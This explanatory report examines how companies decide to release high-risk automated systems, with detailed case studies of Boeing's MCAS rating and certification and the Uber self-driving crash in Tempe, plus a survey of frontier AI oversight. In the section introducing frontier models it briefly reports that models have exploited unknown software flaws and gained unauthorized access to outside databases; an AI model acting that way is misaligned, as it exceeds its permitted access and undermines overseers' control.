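# How Companies Decide to Release High-Risk Automated Systems: Aircraft, Robotaxis, Medical Devices and Frontier AI

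## What a release decision is and how outsiders learn about it

A release decision is a company's choice to put a system, or a new version of it, into use, with or without limits. Aircraft makers, operators of self-driving cars, makers of medical devices and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all make these decisions about automated systems that can injure or kill people. Most of the work happens inside the company, in tests, documents and meetings that the public never sees. In some industries a government agency must also agree before anyone uses the system, while in others the company can decide alone.

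Companies normally make the decision at a release gate, a point in development that a system may not pass until named people approve stated evidence. A self-driving car must pass one gate before its first drive on a public road, another before its first drive with nobody behind the wheel, and another before it carries its first paying passenger. Its software keeps changing after that, so the company must decide again whether to release each new version.

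### From hazard rating to stopping

An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. A company runs driverless taxis on city streets and has written a new version of its software that can also drive on freeways.

Its engineers first list the ways the new version could fail. They give each failure a hazard rating, a severity class that determines how rare the failure must be and how much proof the company needs. Needless braking on an empty side street might be rated minor, but the same braking at 65 miles an hour with a truck close behind could kill someone. Ratings also depend on what the engineers expect people to do. If they assume that a remote operator will notice a stalled car and move it in time, they may give the failure a milder rating. The operator is then a human backstop, a person the design relies on to catch the system's failures. A rating that is too mild is hard to correct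 later, because the failure gets less testing and may never come up at a senior meeting.

Before the results come in, the company writes down its acceptance criteria, the conditions the evidence must meet for approval. One might be that the predicted rate of injury crashes is lower than that of human drivers on the same freeways. Managers who set the threshold after seeing the results would be tempted to pick one the software already meets.

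Companies test robotaxis in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads with a trained driver on board. These tests provide little direct evidence about the rarest and worst outcomes. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the company can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. To demonstrate a rate below one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States, it would need about 300 million miles without a death, all on the same version of the software. Because that is impractical before every update, companies base the argument for release on simulated crashes, near misses, minor collisions and checks that the engineers finished the analyses they had planned.

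At the review meeting, the people who ran the tests present the results to more senior colleagues. Some companies organize the material as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The approvers judge the residual risk, the risk that remains with all safeguards in place.

Approvers usually decide how to release a system as well as whether to release it. For this reason, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, call approval at the robotaxi company Waymo "a much more nuanced decision than a binary pass/fail determination". Approvers can cap the number of vehicles or miles, exclude certain cities or weather, or admit only some users. These limits reduce exposure to the risk. Suppose the approvers in the invented company expect one injury crash per million miles but admit that the true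 figure could be five. At that higher rate, 10 million miles would mean 50 injury crashes, while a cap of 200,000 miles would limit the number to one. The cap doesn't make the software safer per mile, but it lets the company discover its mistake after fewer injury crashes.

After approval, a company often begins a staged rollout, in which a small share of users, places or vehicles gets the system first and wider use depends on the results. Staff compare how the system performs in use with what the tests predicted. Ideally, the company also has a stop rule, which is a condition set in advance for withdrawing or restricting the system. Without one, the decision to stop may fall to the people who approved the release, when stopping would be expensive and embarrassing. Stopping must also be technically possible. A taxi operator can call its own cars back to the depot, but an AI developer cannot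 retrieve copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

### The systems

Boeing's MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) is flight software that automatically pushes the nose of a 737 MAX airliner down in certain conditions. Boeing expected pilots, who were largely unaware that MCAS existed, to cope with any malfunction. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

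Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested self-driving software in modified Volvo SUVs, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if needed. One of these cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, carried passengers in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat until October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and California suspended its permits. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In 2025 Favarò and colleagues, all Waymo employees, described Waymo as the only company doing so at scale in the United States.

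Software-driven medical devices include pumps that deliver measured doses of a drug and programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan. Manufacturers often revise the software after the first sale and must then decide whether the changed device is still safe enough to sell.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, such as the strongest versions of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. It has no single use whose failures engineers could list, so developers look for dangerous abilities. A capability threshold is a level of such ability, for example in breaking into computers, at which a company's own rules require stronger safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026) reports that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A check at public launch may also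 come late, because developers often begin with internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems before or without public release.

### Whose consent the company needs

The four industries differ sharply in who outside the company must agree before a release in the United States.

| System | Who must agree | Form of consent |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner, including its flight software | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Certification of the design |
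| Medical device | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for many devices | Clearance, if the device is similar enough to one already on sale, or approval on evidence of safety and effectiveness |
| Robotaxi | The state, where its law demands a permit | Permit to test or to carry passengers |
| Frontier AI model | Nobody, in most cases | None; developers may offer the government early access |

A regulator's consent can be less independent than it looks. The FAA uses delegated approval, in which a regulator lets a company's employees make findings on the regulator's behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented several cases where Boeing employees with this authority failed to alert the FAA to possible safety or certification problems.

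Oversight of self-driving cars depends largely on the state. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, examined the Uber crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. It urged the state to require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention, and to have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit.

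Federal policy on AI models relies on cooperation. Under the White House's June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the resulting framework covers only closed models, which developers do not publish for download, and the administration did not plan to release the framework's text. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, under agreements that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes as voluntary.

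State laws also require disclosure. In California, a developer must post a transparency report before deployment and report critical safety incidents to the state. Lawmakers chose these requirements instead of advance approval, a choice the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, which the AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Illinois added further requirements (KPMG, 2026). In December 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing an audit.

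A company that can release a system without permission can still be ordered to withdraw it. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models already on the market, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It objected to the order but accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. The administration had lifted the restrictions by June 30, after a Commerce Department review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

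### What each kind of record can prove

Outsiders reconstruct release decisions from documents that people wrote for other purposes, and some of these are stronger evidence than others. Accident investigations are most reliable on the physical sequence of events. The NTSB used the Uber car's own data to determine, to within hundredths of a second, when the operator began to steer before impact. Its reports also give a probable cause, contributing factors and recommendations. When the NTSB attributes a crash partly to a company's "inadequate safety culture", as it did with Uber, it is making an expert judgment, which cannot be as precise as the timing.

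Legislators can obtain more of a company's files. The House committee's inquiry into the 737 MAX took 18 months, gathered an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA and others, and included five public hearings and dozens of interviews. The majority party's staff wrote the final report, so the internal documents it reproduces are more reliable evidence than its conclusions. Witnesses at hearings and in lawsuits often testify under oath, at the risk of prosecution if they lie, but poor memory and self-interest can still distort their testimony.

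How far a court opinion settles the facts depends on the stage of the case. After a trial without a jury, a judge makes findings of fact on evidence that both sides could contest. When a defendant asks for dismissal at the start, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. An opinion on such a request may quote revealing board minutes, but it does not establish what happened.

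Companies sometimes hire a law firm to investigate them and then publish the result. The lawyers can read internal messages and question staff whom no journalist could reach, so their reports are often good evidence of who knew what and when. But the company pays them and usually defines the questions. Papers that companies write about their own methods are even weaker evidence of any one decision. Favarò and colleagues describe Waymo's approval process in detail but give no numerical targets, so outsiders can learn how the company intends to decide but can't check whether a given release met the standard.

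In the Anthropic episode, the company's statement is good evidence of what it did and what it objected to, but weak evidence of the government's reasons, because by Anthropic's own account the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed one part of the account, that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Incident reports to California may add to the record on AI, but the state will publish them only as anonymized summaries, starting in 2027, so it will be hard to connect an incident with the decision to release the model.

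### Missing successes and clear warnings

Good release decisions leave little trace because investigations usually follow failures. There are 600,000 pages on the 737 MAX, whereas Favarò and colleagues mention in a footnote that single events have in the past blocked an entire Waymo deployment or restricted an active one. They give no dates, places or reasons. If those decisions to hold back were sound, other companies would want to study them.

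This imbalance limits what anyone can infer from the famous cases. The House committee lists cost and schedule pressure among the main themes of the MAX disaster. Such pressure is common in industry, and one would also need to look at programs that faced it and ended well to know how much it raises the risk of a bad release. Company papers tend to favor the company, since each firm chooses which of its practices to describe.

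Hindsight distorts the record in a second way, through hindsight bias, which is the belief that an event was more predictable than it really was. Psychologists measure it by giving two groups the same account of a situation and telling only one group how it ended. Both groups then estimate how likely that ending was, and the informed group is told to ignore what it knows. The bias is the gap between the two estimates. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews a literature of more than 800 papers and concludes that the effect routinely influences judgments of a defendant's past conduct, even though the law of many countries allows judgment only on what the person could reasonably have known at the time. In one of its examples, a doctor is accused of missing a tumor on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A colleague who has seen a later image, with the tumor plainly visible,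 testifies that the first doctor should have spotted it.

They also find that the bias grows with the quality of the story. This is a problem for accident reports, which arrange events into a chain that ends in a crash. In *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, Dekker notes that investigators are rarely present when the events happen and must piece together what people were thinking from many sources. He adds that after a bad surprise, people would rather replace the individuals involved than revise their beliefs about the system that made it possible.

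According to Roese and Vohs, knowledge gained from an accident should guide the design of the next release gate but should not be used to judge whether earlier approvers were careless. The best evidence for that judgment is what people wrote before the accident. One example is Boeing's internal test data, which recorded that a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, whereas federal guidelines assume four seconds.

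Even a warning dated before an accident needs to be compared with the other warnings managers received. Suppose engineers at a manufacturer write 500 memos a year about serious flaws, and one of them precedes a crash. Investigators will find that memo and quote it. Whether the managers were reckless to set it aside depends partly on how many of the other 499 described real dangers and how managers could have told which ones did, but the public rarely sees those memos.

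## Rating the hazard: MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing engineers asked about MCAS in writing several times before the first crash. The answers relied on Boeing's judgment, made early in the program, that an unwanted activation would not be severe enough to require a second sensor. Aircraft makers have a standard method for turning such a judgment into a design requirement.

### Severity classes and the arithmetic of one sensor

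For each function on an aircraft, engineers rate what would happen if it stopped working, or if it worked when nobody wanted it to. The industry generally uses these classes and limits for airliners:

| Hazard rating | Effect of the failure | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or a little more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) |
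| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work, possibly some injuries | 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |

A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 67 years to fly a billion hours. In practice, the catastrophic limit therefore means that the failure should never happen while the aircraft type is in service.

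A catastrophic rating also means that no single part's failure may cause the outcome, however reliable the part is. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes this principle from an FAA circular on small aircraft, and airliner certification follows it too.

An angle-of-attack sensor is a small vane on the side of the nose that measures the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. Every 737 MAX has two, but the original MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them from one flight to the next.

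Suppose that such a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in a million flight hours. The figure is invented, because the public counts don't yield a real one. The House committee cites a CNN tally of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment, but the tally mixes trivial faults with serious ones and comes without a total of hours flown. With the invented rate, the arithmetic looks like this:

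| Design | False activations per flight hour | Strictest rating whose limit it meets |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10⁻⁶ | Major |
| Two sensors that must agree, with unrelated faults | 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹² | Catastrophic |
| Two sensors that must agree, with one fault in 100 affecting both | 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ | Hazardous |

Adding a second sensor reduces the risk by less than multiplying the two sensors' failure probabilities would suggest, because a shared cause, such as ice or a mechanic's repeated error, can affect both. When two sensors disagree, the software also can't determine which is wrong, so it has to switch the function off. That is acceptable only if the aircraft can fly safely without it.

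The remaining safeguard is the crew. If false activations occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and kill people only when the pilots fail to cope, the pilots can fail in at most one of every thousand activations to keep the rate of fatal failures within the catastrophic limit. Hazard assessments don't normally include a pilot failure rate. They assume the crew will respond as expected, which leads to a milder rating, and a system with that rating may be allowed to rely on a single sensor.

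### The original design and the simulator test

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing decided it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete. Instead, it put larger engines on the existing 737. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, the engines had to be mounted further forward and higher on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. One problem appeared in the wind-up turn, a tightening high-speed turn that test pilots fly for certification. As the pilots pulled back on the control column, the resistance decreased, but federal rules require a smooth response. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found them insufficient and decided to use software instead.

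The first version of MCAS acted only at high speed and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high. It could move the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing had already built a system of the same name into the Air Force's KC-46 tanker. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the controls. Boeing therefore knew how to build a more forgiving design, although the tanker was a different aircraft with different requirements.

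On November 1, 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about simulator tests in which the stabilizer kept moving without a pilot's command during a wind-up turn. One pilot recognized the problem and, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than 10 seconds to reach the switches that cut power to the stabilizer motor, and found the outcome "catastrophic" because the aircraft was flying too fast to recover. The engineer asked whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots react quickly enough to justify a hazardous rating, or whether to assume that some would be too slow and "step up to catastrophic".

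Boeing chose the milder option, rating an unwanted activation of MCAS as hazardous in the wind-up turn and major in ordinary flight. In its internal requirements document for MCAS, which it called a coordination sheet, Boeing justified the hazardous rating "with pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork". The same paragraph gave four seconds as the typical reaction time and recorded that a reaction slower than 10 seconds had been catastrophic.

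At the hypothetical failure rate of 10⁻⁶, a single sensor satisfies both ratings. In ordinary flight, that rate is within the limit for a major failure. In the wind-up turn the limit is 10⁻⁷, but airliners almost never fly that way. If they do so for one hour in a thousand, the combined probability is 10⁻⁹. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out the design under the single-failure rule, whatever the sensor's failure rate.

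The result should have worried anyone relying on pilots to respond in time, even though two pilots in a simulator are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, and the wind-up turn is less forgiving than a normal climb. If only one pilot in a thousand were too slow, a test of two pilots would have about a 0.2 percent chance of including one. Testing more pilots in more ordinary conditions would have been the easiest way to find out whether the slow response was a fluke.

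### The 2016 extension

In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly when it approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. The stabilizer has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, because the air flows over the tail with less force. Boeing therefore raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it to 2.5 degrees, about four times the old limit. The extended version also no longer required high G-forces to activate, since low-speed stalls don't involve them. A false reading from one vane could now activate MCAS shortly after takeoff, once the crew had retracted the flaps.

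Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX program, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the change at a meeting on March 30, 2016. The coordination sheet from that date contains the new limit of 2.5 degrees. It also repeats the earlier passage on the hazard almost word for word, including the four-second reaction time and the finding that a 10-second reaction would be catastrophic. The hazard rating did not change, even though the system had become much stronger and could now act in everyday flight.

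The FAA later convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes the change as a move from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The panel asked whether poor communication explains why nobody worked through the consequences of adapting software written for high-speed turns to low-speed stalls. It also found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not describe the change.

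Teal told the House committee's staff in 2020 that when he approved MCAS he hadn't known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds. Leverkuhn hadn't known of the 10-second result either. Engineers on the program reported to the heads of their own disciplines, and none reported directly to Teal. A rating of major or hazardous helps explain why senior managers didn't know more. It gave them reason to think the hazard was under control, and the evidence against the rating was in a technical document they had little reason to open.

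### The engineers' questions

The clearest warning about the angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor came on December 17, 2015, when a Boeing engineer who was also authorized to act for the FAA asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether the software made some check. Boeing kept MCAS dependent on a single sensor, and the committee concluded that the engineer's colleagues had not examined the concern thoroughly enough.

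The subject came up again after a test flight on June 13, 2016, in which MCAS kept undoing a pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft (set the stabilizer for steady flight). The same engineer recommended a formal investigation. Two days later, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, an error that checking the software's logic could have revealed at the time. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. The reply was that it probably wasn't, except that a pilot could fight the system and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim" (with the stabilizer far out of position).

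A review meeting on June 22 concluded that MCAS needed no redesign or further flight tests. According to the minutes, a falsely high reading could make MCAS move the stabilizer, but other systems would also be reacting and MCAS was small in comparison. Boeing later told the committee that the engineers and pilots involved had used their combined expertise to judge that a crew could handle repeated activation with familiar techniques. In a presentation to the FAA in December 2018, after the first crash, the company said that they had considered repeated activations no worse than a single one. It also said that this reasoning was in an email and not in the formal certification records.

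The engineers' grounds for closing these questions were weak, even without hindsight. One answer was factually wrong, and the other relied on pilot reactions that Boeing had tested only on a very small scale, with a bad result. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the redesigned aircraft, it listed the single sensor as safety issue number one and the repeated commands as number two.

### The price of simulator training

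Pilots who already fly one version of an aircraft need "differences training" before they fly another. The FAA sorts this training into levels A to E. Level B can be a computer course with a test at the end, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing wanted nothing above Level B for pilots moving from the previous model, the 737 NG, to the MAX. Simulators for the MAX were scarce, and airlines with thousands of pilots would have needed months or years to train everyone in them.

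Boeing also had money at stake. In December 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the MAX and the earlier 737 model interchangeably. It also agreed to cover certain extra training costs if the FAA required simulators or more than 10 hours of training. The House committee puts Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million, but that total apparently includes 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. The aircraft in service and on firm order in late 2019 would account for about $280 million.

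It is unclear how much the contract itself influenced the engineers. Leverkuhn and Teal said they took no part in negotiating it and were largely unaware of it. But people throughout the program knew about the training goal behind it. In May 2013 Teal sent senior colleagues a list of open risks, including the risk that adding MCAS might require training beyond Level B. He told the committee in 2020 that he didn't recall any such concern.

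Later that month a group of employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They warned in their meeting summary that if Boeing emphasized it as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name only within the company and to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabilizer. This description was technically accurate, but the summary shows that the group chose it to draw attention away from what was new.

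Managers rejected a proposal called synthetic airspeed in 2013, partly because of the same goal. The system estimates the aircraft's speed from other data so that its computers can detect false sensor readings. The committee found that Boeing left it out because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. The system might not have prevented the crashes. It could have exposed the bad data, but it would have stopped MCAS only if Boeing had also programmed MCAS to respond to the result.

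In a July 2014 press release, Boeing promised customers that 737 NG pilots would need no simulator course to fly the MAX, more than two years before the FAA decided the question. FAA specialists in Seattle were not persuaded, and an internal memo of May 2015 listed six MAX systems that might require more training, with simulators likely for three of them. The list did not include MCAS. The FAA later accepted that Boeing had resolved these concerns, and in August 2016 it provisionally set the training requirement at Level B. The FAA estimated that pilots could finish the approved course in about two hours.

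The specialists made that decision without knowing about the stronger MCAS. At 11:16 a.m. on March 30, 2016, a few hours after the leadership meeting began, Boeing's chief 737 technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change. The committee found no evidence showing whether Forkner knew about it that morning.

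That November, after seeing MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator, Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. In January 2017 he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables listing the differences between the two models. Southwest had received two slides about MCAS in 2014, but they described the weaker version, and the information did not reach its pilots. Most MAX pilots first learned of the system after the Lion Air crash.

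Boeing gave two reasons for removing MCAS from the manual. Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive until December 2019, said that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly, not every detail of the systems. Leverkuhn and Teal said that similarity between the models was a safety measure, since a pilot might fly an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon. Both points have some force. But when Boeing rated the hazard, it assumed that pilots would recognize the failure quickly, and the 2012 email had tied that assumption to training in and knowledge of MCAS. Removing the system from the manual therefore weakened a safeguard that Boeing's own assessment relied on.

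### Delegated approval at Boeing

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegates some approvals. At Boeing, it does this through the Organization Designation Authorization program, and the employees who hold the authority are called authorized representatives. The FAA decides which parts of the certification to delegate, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans.

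The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving the two safety assessments that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted the stabilizer assessment and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but also delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. Final certification followed in March. The FAA therefore delegated approval of the documents most relevant to MCAS in the last months of the program, when any serious objection would have cost Boeing the most.

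Authorized representatives are supposed to monitor the company from inside on the FAA's behalf. The engineer who asked about the single sensor was one, and at least four others prepared, reviewed, approved or received the coordination sheets that recorded the catastrophic 10-second result. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to. A representative also agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. In 2017, another agreed to delay until 2020 the repair of an alert that did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. The alert should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing and the FAA did not consider it essential to safety, but on the Lion Air aircraft a working alert could have helped the crew or the mechanics identify the bad sensor.

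Pressure from Boeing may explain part of the silence. In an internal company survey in November 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded reported undue influence. The multinational panel also saw signs of "undue pressures" on them (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The FAA was poorly equipped to compensate. The panel found that the agency had assigned "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" to the new design and that they knew too little about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019).

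The FAA might have missed the problem even if it had delegated less. On the same aircraft, its managers accepted Boeing's protection of the rudder cables against debris from a broken engine, although at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, had advised against it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took no position on whether delegation is desirable in general, but was concerned that the arrangement had become cumbersome enough to stifle communication. For MCAS, poor communication seems a more useful diagnosis than too much delegation, because people acting for the FAA had the decisive facts but no duty or habit of passing them on.

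### Boeing's defence

Boeing's first defense is that it complied with the regulations. Teal told the House committee that the design and certification process had determined that the MAX was safe. An unfinished FAA review from early 2019 partly supports him, because it found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no breach of the regulations.

Because the MAX was a modified 737, Boeing could certify unchanged parts under older standards, some dating from 1967. The multinational panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for such modifications, but that the procedure dealt poorly with the combined effect of many changes and with human behavior. In its covering letter, the panel warned that meeting every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety". Compliance is therefore a reasonable defense against a charge of lawbreaking but a weak justification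 for releasing the aircraft, because Boeing had information that the rules did not require.

Boeing also says it used accepted assumptions. It treated a false MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, for which FAA guidance assumed the four-second response. The panel could find no studies supporting the guidance and noted that pilots in real accidents have often taken much longer to respond.

In its September 2019 recommendations, the NTSB raised the more specific objection that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all the effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor at once. Besides triggering MCAS, the fault sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produces conflicting speed and altitude readings. The NTSB cited a federal rule that requires manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew receives and the crew's ability to detect the fault,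 so the lack of testing casts some doubt on the claim of full compliance.

MCAS activated falsely on three flights, and the crews responded differently each time. On the first, the day before the Lion Air crash, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit realized that the crew should cut power to the stabilizer motor, and the aircraft landed safely. The other two flights crashed, killing everyone aboard. Boeing can fairly say that the procedure worked when a crew used it. But the design could tolerate only one failure in a thousand, and two of the three flights had ended in crashes, while the crew that landed safely had needed a third pilot's help. The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX with every possible alert included, to have other airliners checked for the same omission and to develop better methods for predicting how pilots respond.

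The evidence on disclosure is more mixed. Boeing maintains that it told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name, described it as new, and repeatedly said that it now worked at low speed. FAA staff saw the extended version in flight tests. The House committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS. The multinational panel found that separate groups received the information in fragments, so nobody at the FAA could easily see its importance. Neither account explains why the 10-second result stayed in Boeing's files through six versions of the coordination sheet from 2015 to 2018. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of sharing any of those versions with the FAA.

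### The 2020 law and the criminal case

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS that can command the aircraft without the pilot. Before the FAA delegates findings on critical design features, it must review the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The FAA also approves the appointment of authorized representatives, and companies face penalties if supervisors interfere with the representatives' work. An engineer with a result like the one from 2012 would now have a much clearer duty to report it, but the act can't guarantee that the FAA will have enough experts to judge the information it receives.

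In 2022 Congress exempted two unfinished MAX variants from a new standard for cockpit alerts, on condition that the whole MAX fleet receive another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to act only once per event. It had also recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots since January 2020.

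The criminal case was about whether Boeing had deceived the FAA, not about the design of MCAS. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. Boeing accepted the facts and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, in return for a deferred prosecution. Prosecutors said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Mark Forkner, one of the two pilots and the only person to stand trial, argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him MCAS had been extended to low speeds. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

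The department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate compliance program. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms that December. In May 2025 the two sides agreed to a deal without a conviction, under which Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families of the victims. O'Connor granted the government's request to dismiss the charge in November 2025, though he said he did not think the deal served the public interest. No court ruled on whether Boeing's hazard rating had been reasonable.

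## Measuring readiness: Uber's self-driving test cars

Boeing relied on pilots to handle a rare malfunction in a finished aircraft. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) relied on people far more heavily because its self-driving software was unfinished and made mistakes every day, which an operator in the driver's seat had to correct before anyone got hurt. Uber called this testing, but people in Tempe, Arizona, had to share the road with the cars, so each choice about where the cars drove, how fast and with how many people on board was a release decision. Uber could make these choices alone because Arizona required no application for tests with a person in the car.

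On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. According to the NTSB, the software never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road.

The software predicted an object's path partly from its type. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It treated crossing the road as an expected path for pedestrians only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg's classification changed repeatedly, so the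 software kept discarding the positions that showed her moving steadily toward the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
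| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow gently |

Uber deliberately programmed the software to wait one second before braking if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber also expected the operator to take over, although no alarm sounded until the second had passed. After that, the car braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not just to make an unavoidable impact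 less severe.

Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The concern was legitimate, because in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in Uber's records, another vehicle had run into the back of a test car. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be technically reasonable, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk to the public.

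The lost second probably mattered less than the four seconds before it, when a correct prediction would have left time to stop. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking at 0.7 g would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to about 18. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 miles an hour.

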